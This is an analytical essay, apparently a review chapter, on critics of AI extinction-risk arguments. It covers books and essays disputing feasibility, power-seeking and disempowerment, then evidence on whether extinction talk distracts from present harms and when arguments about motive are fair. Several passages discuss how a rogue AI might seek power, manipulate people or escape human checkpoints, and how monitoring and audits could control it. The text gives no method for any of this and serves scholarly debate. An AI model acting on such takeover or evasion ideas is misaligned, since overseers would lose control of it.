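The authors also argue that hard benchmarks, such as the FrontierMath collection of difficult mathematics problems, measure only the ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The institute could reply that this is still a test with known answers, but it couldn't say the same of the proofs of open conjectures that followed in November.

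### Books by journalists, and an essay on the apocalypse

In April 2025, Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, published *More Everything Forever*, a trade book about the futures that technology billionaires imagine, including space colonies, immortality and superintelligence. Interviewed about the book in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he mostly criticizes the billionaires' ideology and motives. He says they hold "almost a religious faith" about how the world works, which goes back to eugenics and conveniently lets them equate their own interests with humanity's. He also objects to the concepts of AGI and superintelligence, calling them "extraordinarily ill-defined".

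Reviewers who disagree about Becker's book describe its emphasis in similar terms. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) admires the book and writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that it is about AI as an idea and a myth and contains little about working systems. The futurist David Wood (2025), who counts himself among AI safety activists, hates it. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, he accuses Becker of setting aside Bostrom's warnings because of what Bostrom has said about race, and Musk's because Musk is naive about settling Mars. If that is accurate, Becker rejects claims because of who makes them.

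Yet Wood's own list of complaints shows that the book has premise arguments too. According to Wood, Becker argues that:

- a superintelligence would require a full understanding and copy of the human brain, which is far off because individual neurons may do a good deal of computing themselves;
- intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could have more of than we do;
- exponential trends in computing slow down and stop.

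Each of these is a reason to doubt feasibility that doesn't depend on Becker's opinion of billionaires. Wood answers that today's systems gained their abilities by learning, not by copying a brain, and that progress needn't be exponential as long as it continues until AI can help design better AI. He also imagines a chimpanzee reassuring his friends that humans can't be a threat because no single quantity measures everything humans do better. Wood is a hostile reviewer and may well have made Becker's arguments look weaker than they are, but he had no reason to invent them.

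Becker makes another argument from physics in the interview. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. Within a few centuries people would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and in roughly a thousand years they would need the Sun's entire output. This is a good objection to plans for endless growth, but it doesn't apply to rogue AI, because a machine could overpower us with a tiny fraction of the energy people already use.

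Becker comes closer to a useful objection when he says climate change is a problem of political persuasion that a superintelligence could solve only by taking over the world. Like Jaiswal's remark about war and hunger, this could have led to doubts about whether AI could disempower humanity. But in the interview Becker doesn't ask how a machine would take over, and says only that we don't want it to happen.

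Becker reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic* in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", then discussed it on video with his friend Dave Karpf. Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* lists the highlights of their discussion, including a serious complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. Karpf is proudest of the joke that Rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood.

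Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a work of reporting on OpenAI. Hao, who began covering AI in 2018, interviewed people at every level of the company. She had the idea for the book in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, after writing a magazine series on what she called AI colonialism. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls the book a "jaw-dropping indictment". C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* describes her comparison between AI companies and empires that seized resources and exploited labour, and lists harms from systemic racism to environmental damage. These passages concern present harms and motive. Hao set out to report what a company did, so it would be unreasonable to fault her for not settling whether its products could one day kill us.

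*The AI Apocalypse* (2026), by the essayist Ruby Thelot, explains the extinction argument more fully than most critics do, including misaligned goals, the paperclip machine and the treacherous turn. Thelot responds with theology. He identifies six stages in religious prophecies of the end of the world (a soiled world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia) and matches each to a stage in the story told about AI. He concludes that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy.

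Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The list could have supported a premise argument, since so many failed predictions are some reason to distrust the next one. That argument would be weak, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction that everyone will die.

### Critics who go through the premises

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, four computer scientists replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement. Three of them, including Richards, work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. They call extinction by a rogue machine "extremely unlikely" but not impossible. Unlike Bender, they think current models arguably have some understanding of the world. They also grant, for the sake of argument,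 that people could build a superintelligence, and ask what would have to happen next.

Their central section, on how species die out, has 1,187 words, which makes it longer than the whole of Hanna and Bender's *Scientific American* essay. They deny that cleverer species naturally exterminate less clever ones. Plants probably helped to cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species in the Late Devonian period, and many of the victims were more intelligent than plants. When one species does destroy another, it competes with it for resources, hunts it or changes its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI can do none of these on its own at present:

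- People supply AI with its energy, chips and raw materials. A superintelligence would recognise this and preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.
- A machine could kill large numbers of people only if somebody gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments can refuse to do that.
- Data centres do not build themselves, so people decide how much energy AI uses.

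The "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument is that companies would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before any of this changed, and that each step would give people a chance to intervene. This challenges Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking and disempowerment. The reply to the possibility that a machine would manipulate people into doing the work is less developed. It is mainly to teach people to recognise manipulation, as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. There is little discussion of whether alignment is difficult.

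Richards and colleagues write that most of the researchers who raise the alarm about existential risk probably have real concerns and sincerely want to reduce it, and they make no accusations about motive. They also criticise the many people in AI ethics who, in their view, dismiss progress in AI altogether. The rest of the essay is mostly about priorities, including the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

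Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to the ethics community. Narayanan has worked for years on fairness in machine learning, and much of their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about predictive software that harms people because it doesn't work. One chapter covers the existential threat, and they developed their case in a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). The title of their magazine article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, makes the same complaint about the safety side that the safety side makes about its critics. The article summarises their position that AI will be a big deal in the way that electricity and the internet were, and that society can adapt to it with safety research and the right regulations.

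Narayanan and Kapoor dispute more of Carlsmith's premises than anyone else discussed here. On alignment difficulty, they argue that people can keep an imperfect system under control with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. On power-seeking, they argue that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. On disempowerment, they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They also expect businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

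### Genre, audience and author

The table compares these texts with the core texts and Torres's Truthdig essay. It leaves out Hao's book, which is reporting. The last column lists the premises that each text gives a reason to doubt, even a weak one.

| Text | Genre | Main kinds of passage | Premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR statement | Public reply | Proposals, motive, hype, present harms | None on the first count |
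| Hanna and Bender, *Scientific American* | Magazine essay | Present harms, premise arguments | Feasibility |
| Gebru and Torres, TESCREAL article | Journal article | Ideology | Feasibility, in passing |
| Torres, Truthdig | Magazine essay | Ideology, premise arguments | Disempowerment, and the step to extinction |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con*, chapter 6 | Trade book | Hype, ideology, present harms, some premise arguments | Feasibility |
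| Coding Rights letter | Open letter | Present harms, who gets heard | None |
| *Unsocial Intelligence* | Conference paper | Concept objections | None |
| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Conference paper | Concept objections, hype | None |
| AI Now Institute chapter | Policy report | Motive, hype, concept objections | Feasibility |
| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | Trade book | Ideology, motive, some premise arguments | Feasibility |
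| Thelot | Essay | Ideology | None |
| Richards and colleagues | Magazine essay | Premise arguments, present harms | Power-seeking, disempowerment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Book chapter, long essay | Premise arguments | Alignment difficulty, power-seeking, disempowerment |

Genre best predicts whether a text disputes a premise of the argument for existential risk. All three magazine essays from 2023 dispute at least one. The DAIR statement and the open letter, each about a page long, dispute none, and the academic papers contain almost no arguments of this kind. The papers address narrower questions, such as where the goal of AGI came from, what the term means and whether researchers should pursue it.

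The same people also argued differently in different genres. Bender co-wrote the DAIR statement in March 2023, and that August gave a fifth of an essay to arguments about the premises of existential risk claims. Torres spent more than a third of the Truthdig essay on such arguments, but the article with Gebru contains only a remark about past failures. Mitchell's 2023 statement accuses longtermists of a dangerous ideology, while her 2025 paper criticizes a definition in detail. Co-authors and length changed along with the genre, so these differences can't confidently be attributed to genre alone. Gebru signed or co-wrote three of the texts in the table, and none of them seriously disputes a premise, but none is an essay about whether AI could kill everyone.

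Audience matters less. *Noema* and *Scientific American* both have general readers, yet Richards and colleagues made no accusations about motive in *Noema*. Still, the two conference papers, written for other researchers, contain the fewest accusations, and the texts written for officials and journalists contain the most discussion of who benefits and who gets heard.

Which premise a text disputes depends more on its author than on its genre, since a magazine essayist can dispute any premise. Bender and Hanna, Becker and the AI Now Institute all doubt that AI will be capable enough to pose an existential risk. The last two texts in the table are by computer scientists, who are more willing to suppose that AI will become very capable and ask whether people would lose control of it.

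Most of the ethics writers who disputed any premise of the existential risk argument disputed feasibility, and that objection has held up poorly. The superforecasters had largely accepted that premise, and the AI systems of 2026 have supported it more than any other.

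## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The DAIR statement, Hanna and Bender's *Scientific American* essay and *The AI Con* all claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* devoted an editorial to this claim.

Critics who say extinction talk distracts from present harms mean different things. Some mean that it diverts public attention. Richards and colleagues argued in *Noema* that people and institutions can attend to only so much at once and take cues from each other about what matters. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, was concerned about money and legislators' time. Thorstad has argued that companies use the subject to look responsible while they escape blame for harm they are already causing. The AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks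 today* reprints the core of the *Nature* editorial. The editorial also argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It adds that the idea lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate.

One version of the claim can be true while another is false. For example, newspaper readers might worry about deepfakes as much as ever while a minister invites only chief executives to discuss AI.

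### What the claim would prove

Even if every version of the distraction claim were true, AI could still kill everyone. If hurricane warnings keep a city council from repairing a dangerous bridge, people may die when the bridge falls, but the storm will be no weaker. The distraction claim is about what to do first, which depends partly on how likely extinction is.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, made a similar complaint about the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He starts from the risk management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He uses commercial aviation as a yardstick. About 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year give roughly one accident per ten million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.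 This limit is less extreme than it sounds, since a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be anywhere near that sure.

Price's rule is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't settle how much of the agenda extinction should take up. A critic could accept the rule, think one official in fifty should work on the subject, and still object that ten do. Price answers that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, so it is inefficient to separate them. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for talking about both. Some measures do help with both, such as requiring companies to disclose their training data, but checking a hiring program for racial bias does very little about rogue AI.

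### The argument step by step

Torben Swoboda, a philosopher at KU Leuven, and six colleagues thought that critics had made the distraction argument mostly in the press and that academics had hardly examined it. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, which came out in *Ethics and Information Technology* online in November 2025 and in print in March 2026, they set it out as follows:

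1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives dominate the policy debate while advocating self-regulation. Companies frame public discussion around future risks. Political leaders aim their legislation at AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

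Neither premise is about whether AI could cause extinction. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Critics of the distraction claim think ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than extinction warnings do, and that money can pay for work on both kinds of risk. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The critics find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Later that year, California's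 governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

They also doubt the second premise, because worry about one danger of AI can spread to others. They accept that there may be some distraction. For example, people worried about present harms may want developers to clean bias out of training data, which people worried about a takeover may think useless. Overall, though, they judge the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

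Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' argument in a form that is harder to defend than necessary, because its first premise lists four effects when one would be enough to distract. They accept that executives are prominent and that their lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. They deny only that talk of extinction is the cause, and their comparison with tobacco makes that denial plausible but involves no measurement. Their evidence on politicians is mostly one governor's decisions and one presidential order. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to want a second opinion on the judgement calls but not to reject the reasoning.

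The other two arguments they reconstruct are the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that we can prevent disaster by guarding against ordinary human recklessness and malice, and Checkpoints for Intervention, which Richards and colleagues made in *Noema*.

### What alarming headlines do to readers

The easiest version of the claim to test is that extinction talk draws public attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

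Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table gives the effect of reading about catastrophe.

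| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked in this form | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked in this form | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for effects that would look significant by chance. After the correction, only the two effects on existential harm and the first study's effect on immediate harm are clearly significant. In that study, people who read about doom thought AI *more* capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction.

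Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the critics. People who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. The corrected P value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study found a slight rise that could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore more cautious in their text than in their title, and report no consistent evidence that warnings of extinction distract people. Participants in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

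These ratings can't measure how people set priorities when attention is scarce. Participants could rate every danger highly, but legislators have time to address only some of them. The experimenters also chose what each person read, so this kind of experiment can't detect whether editors run stories about extinction in place of stories about present harms, such as faulty welfare software.

The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded from the survey that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also limits the finding to individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

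### Policies, searches, followers and grants

For evidence beyond surveys, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 analysis of policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants in the months after the two open letters. Its writer works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on subjects including workers' rights and deepfakes. The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered extinction-related matters, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

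Searches for well-known AI ethics advocates and organisations mostly held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, but a fall of 0.3 for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which the writer concedes is unlikely.

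Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker also gained Twitter followers faster. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year.

Those figures rule out the crude version of the claim, that the warnings deprived the critics of money and attention. They don't show what the critics would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, and a foundation may spend months on a grant, so some of the August money could have been decided on before the letters. Bender's new followers may have come to watch her argue about doom, in which case the dispute gained her an audience without drawing more attention to the workers she wanted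 people to hear about.

### Who gets invited

Critics can still reply that extinction talk narrows who gets consulted about AI, which none of this evidence addresses. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that industry leaders' letters draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert in this conversation". An official might regularly read about biased software and still ask only executives and computer scientists to help write the rules. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), this could happen if people take "AI safety" to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes. Officials who consult safety experts would then leave out those who study present harms, and companies could talk about safety while resisting regulation.

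Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues say in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) that the UK summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI put speculative catastrophes first, and they call the result a "visibility gap". Their review of 167 papers on the harms of large AI models shows how much researchers had documented, but not what officials discussed.

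In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Of the 21 witnesses she lists, eight were executives of technology companies, and five more had past or present ties to the industry. The witnesses included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had all signed at least one of the 2023 warnings. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the DAIR statement, appeared at the last hearing. Nobody on the list represented content moderators, gig workers or people whom the police had wrongly arrested.

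Kak is right about who was at the hearings, but by Leach's account extinction was a small part of what they said. The three ideas she found most often were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead. She argues that the promised benefits pushed present harms aside. The safety side's main request, a pause, fared no better. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms.

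Laws and policy documents support the same conclusion. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and which it covered in detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
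|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Rogue AI appears in fewer than half as many of these documents as discrimination does, so it can't have crowded discrimination out of them. A critic could fairly count the row on dangerous capabilities among the safety side's concerns, though it also covers people who misuse AI to make weapons. The last three rows cover concentrated power, bad jobs and environmental damage, which are among the harms critics stress most, and they support the critics' view that such harms are neglected. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, also found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed across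 21 governance instruments. But American lawmakers have neglected rogue AI too. The counts by Hung and colleagues give a minor bill the same weight as a major order, and they don't show whether attention shifted after 2023.

The best evidence for the critics comes from the European Union, which drew up a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. Early drafts included violations of fundamental rights among the main risks. In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination and privacy to a secondary list, a change CDT objected to in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* noted that the drafters had also changed that list's label from "additional" to "optional". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the risks that every developer of the most powerful models must assess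 under the final code include loss of control but still leave out fundamental rights.

Here, at least, a severe future risk has a firmer place than a present harm. The drafters' stated reason was that a model's developer can't foresee every use, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. They didn't justify the choice by saying that extinction matters more. According to EPD, a network of democracy organisations, civil society organisations made up 11 per cent of the participants, while nearly half came from industry. These figures support Kak's point about who gets invited, but they point more to companies' influence than to fear of extinction.

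The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the two concerns simply compete. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, policymakers had already moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit of February 2025, a month before rights became optional in the draft. A company can also resist rules without warning of extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued, much as the critics do, that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that the predictions were speculative. Meta later refused to sign the European code.

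## When an argument about motive is a fair reply

Nick Clegg called the warnings about AI speculative, which suited Meta, and the head of OpenAI signed one, which may have suited OpenAI. People who complain that ethics writers ignore the extinction argument assume that such facts have no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. The disinterested-person test rests on the same assumption, since it doesn't count passages on motive and ideology as premise arguments. The assumption is correct when a critic is answering an argument, but often wrong when she is judging a claim supported only by someone's word.

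### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a belief because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who supports gun control only because a study showed that voters would not elect her otherwise. Her reason is poor, but the policy may still be good. If supporting it had lost her campaign contributions, we might admire her more, but the policy would be no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a related example, of factory owners whose own studies find that their pollution is within the legal limits. The owners have an interest in that result, but the studies may be sound.

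Safety researchers were accusing critics of this kind of mistake well before 2023. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in an article that quoted an unnamed colleague comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell called the article an ad hominem attack in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and Etzioni apologised for the comparison. But he had also reported a survey in which 67.5 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell answered this argument about timing on its merits, pointing out that Bostrom had never called superintelligence imminent and that a catastrophe 25 years off is still worth preventing.

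*The Archimedean Urge* notes that everyone's beliefs have accidental causes, such as where they were born and what school they went to. If such causes were enough to discredit a belief, they would also discredit Gebru and Hanna's views of large technology companies, which they formed partly by working for one.

### When origins matter

Edward Feser (2023), a philosopher, says it is not a fallacy for a lawyer to tell the jury that a witness has lied before or holds a grudge against the defendant, or for a buyer to bear in mind that a used-car salesman wants to sell a car. The witness and the salesman are asking people to take their word for something, so it matters whether they are trustworthy.

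Yudkowsky explains the difference in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on Read the Sequences, a website of his collected posts. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, we sensibly believe the geologist. If both then give equally good, full technical arguments, and their references check out, it hardly matters who they are. In his notation, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument), which means that someone who knows the whole argument learns nothing more from hearing that an expert believes it. Yudkowsky allows that expertise can still matter, because an expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and a reader who can't follow the argument has to trust somebody.

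The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no reasons, so it can persuade only through the people who signed it, and asking what they stand to gain is a fair reply. By contrast, readers of Carlsmith's report can check for themselves whether a rogue machine could hide a chip factory, whoever paid for the report. A remark about the Future of Life Institute's donors is a fair reply to the 81 words of the pause letter that only assert a danger, but not to the 60 that give reasons.

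Klement describes a related argument that often comes up in religion and ethics. Someone argues that the best explanation for why so many people believe something is that it's true. An opponent may offer a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. If she is right, she has removed one reason for the belief but hasn't shown that it is false. "So many experts are worried" is an argument of this form, and "they are worried because it pays" is a fair reply if there is evidence for it.

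Origins also matter when people with a stake in the conclusion have chosen the evidence. If a company runs twenty tests and publishes only the three that make its model look strongest, all three results may be accurate and still mislead, because nobody outside knows about the other seventeen. This is the best case for Bender's remark that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was advertising copy. The same thing can happen to arguments. If donors pay people to explain why AI is dangerous and almost nobody pays for replies, the "growing body of AI safety literature" to which Häggström appeals will be lopsided even if every article in it is honest. Brennan supports the claim that advanced AI is coming well before 2100 with forecasting models that, by Brennan's own description, were built by people worried about its risks. But donors don't always get the answer that would suit them. Open Philanthropy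 paid for the superforecasters' exercise, which ended with an estimate only a fifth as high as Carlsmith's original one.

A third case is a reason for belief that would be there whether or not the belief was true. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who concludes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A, then learns that the teacher gives everyone an A. Bob would have got the same grade if he were a bad student, so the grade is not evidence that he is a good one. Bourget and Mendelovici say that you lose a justification when you learn that it is no more likely to hold if your belief is true than if it is false. Other evidence is unaffected. In another example, a freak cosmic event gives a girl a fixed belief that ripe Gala apples are red. She later sees plenty of red ones, which justifies her belief even though the apples did not cause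 it.

Gebru and Torres's comparison of AI warnings to religious prophecy could work like the story of the generous teacher. If transhumanists would predict an apocalypse whatever the facts, their predictions wouldn't be evidence of one. But Andreessen belongs to the bundle and doesn't share Yudkowsky's fear, so membership alone can't explain the fear. It is also older than most of the bundle. Dafoe and Russell list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who pointed to such risks. They say that Wiener stated the central problem clearly in 1960, decades before Extropianism, Rationalism or longtermism existed.

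### What a company head's signature is worth

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, and critics say that such warnings help those companies. Suppose you initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious. A signature should raise that estimate only to the extent that the signatory is more likely to sign if the danger is serious than if it isn't. This table uses invented chances of signing for illustration.

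| Signatory | Chance of signing if the danger is serious | Chance of signing if it is not | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retired professor with nothing to gain | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| A company head who gains from warnings | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| A company head who would sign regardless | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A company head who loses by warnings | 20% | 4% | 56% |

The professor is three times as likely to sign if the danger is serious than if it isn't, so that signature raises your estimate from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 43 per cent (odds of 3 to 4). The head would sign either way, so that signature leaves your estimate at 20 per cent. A motive can make a signature worthless as evidence, but it can't lower your estimate below where it started.

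A company head's signature on an extinction warning is evidence against the danger only if heads are more likely to sign when there is little danger. A critic could argue that they are, because a company that really thought its product was deadly would keep quiet about it. If heads signed 30 per cent of the time when the danger was serious and 40 per cent when it wasn't, a 20 per cent estimate of serious danger would fall to about 16 per cent. Klement thinks that sources which point the wrong way more often than the right way are rare.

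It isn't obvious which row describes the real company heads. Talk of extinction may make a product look powerful and lead to rules that small rivals can't afford, but it can also alarm customers and attract regulators and lawsuits. Tobacco executives and Clegg at Meta played risks down, so commercial interest doesn't determine whether executives play them up or down. It would be reasonable to raise your estimate by a few points for the first of these signatures and by less for the second and third, because the three companies' heads work in one small industry and know each other's opinions.

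Hinton and Bengio are better witnesses, because neither was running an AI company in May 2023 and both were warning against their own life's work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that his interests had long led him to play down his colleagues' warnings. He couldn't face the thought that his research might do harm, and he calls this motivated reasoning. Critics usually look for motives for exaggerating the danger, but people in AI who enjoy their work and are well paid for it also have a motive to ignore it.

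### Resignations and share sales

Critics who call company warnings marketing sometimes mean that the companies are lying about what they believe. At other times they mean only that talk of a machine powerful enough to end the world makes a chatbot look like a good investment.

The accusation of lying doesn't fit the people who left in 2026 well. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He called their safety work inadequate, not fake, and said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor would otherwise move faster. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's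 safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports that month in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A company that wanted to look powerful might welcome the first remark, but admitting that it had no such plan would be an odd way to promote a firm that was about to sell shares to the public.

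Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, adds that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on the problem for almost a decade and began long before language models made money. Benton had left Anthropic two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He says that many of his former colleagues are terrified by what they are building.

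These departures are good evidence that some employees are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. They are also a biased sample of employees' views, because newspapers report on engineers who resign in alarm but not on those who stay because they think the danger is remote.

The departures do not show what the chief executives believe either. Bengio says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches much like his own to the UN Security Council, and that they do not act like leaders who truly believe they have a choice. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. But an executive who fears extinction might keep building if he expects a rival to build the machine anyway, and an executive who fears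 nothing would also keep building. Continued growth therefore does little to show whether an executive means what he says. Support for limits that bound his own company would show more. Even that evidence would be unclear, because Benton says that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability, which could deter a sincere executive or give an insincere one an excuse.

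The claim about effects has better support. Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to potential investors, acknowledged existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, which the Associated Press reported that month, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, was the largest initial public offering on record. The warnings did not scare investors away. That puts company heads nearer the second row of the table than the fourth, so their warnings deserve less weight. But the sale does not show that the warnings attracted the money. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, and these investors were also buying a share in some of the most capable AI models in the world.

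Critics who ask about motives have to accept the same question about everyone. Bengio urges safety-minded researchers to leave the big companies, and he also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to hire such people. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bender and Hanna have sold a book in which they argue that AI is overhyped, and foundations pay DAIR to study AI's harms. These interests aren't shameful and don't refute anyone's claims, but each is a reason to judge the argument rather than rely on the person's word.

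### Sorting the safety side's texts

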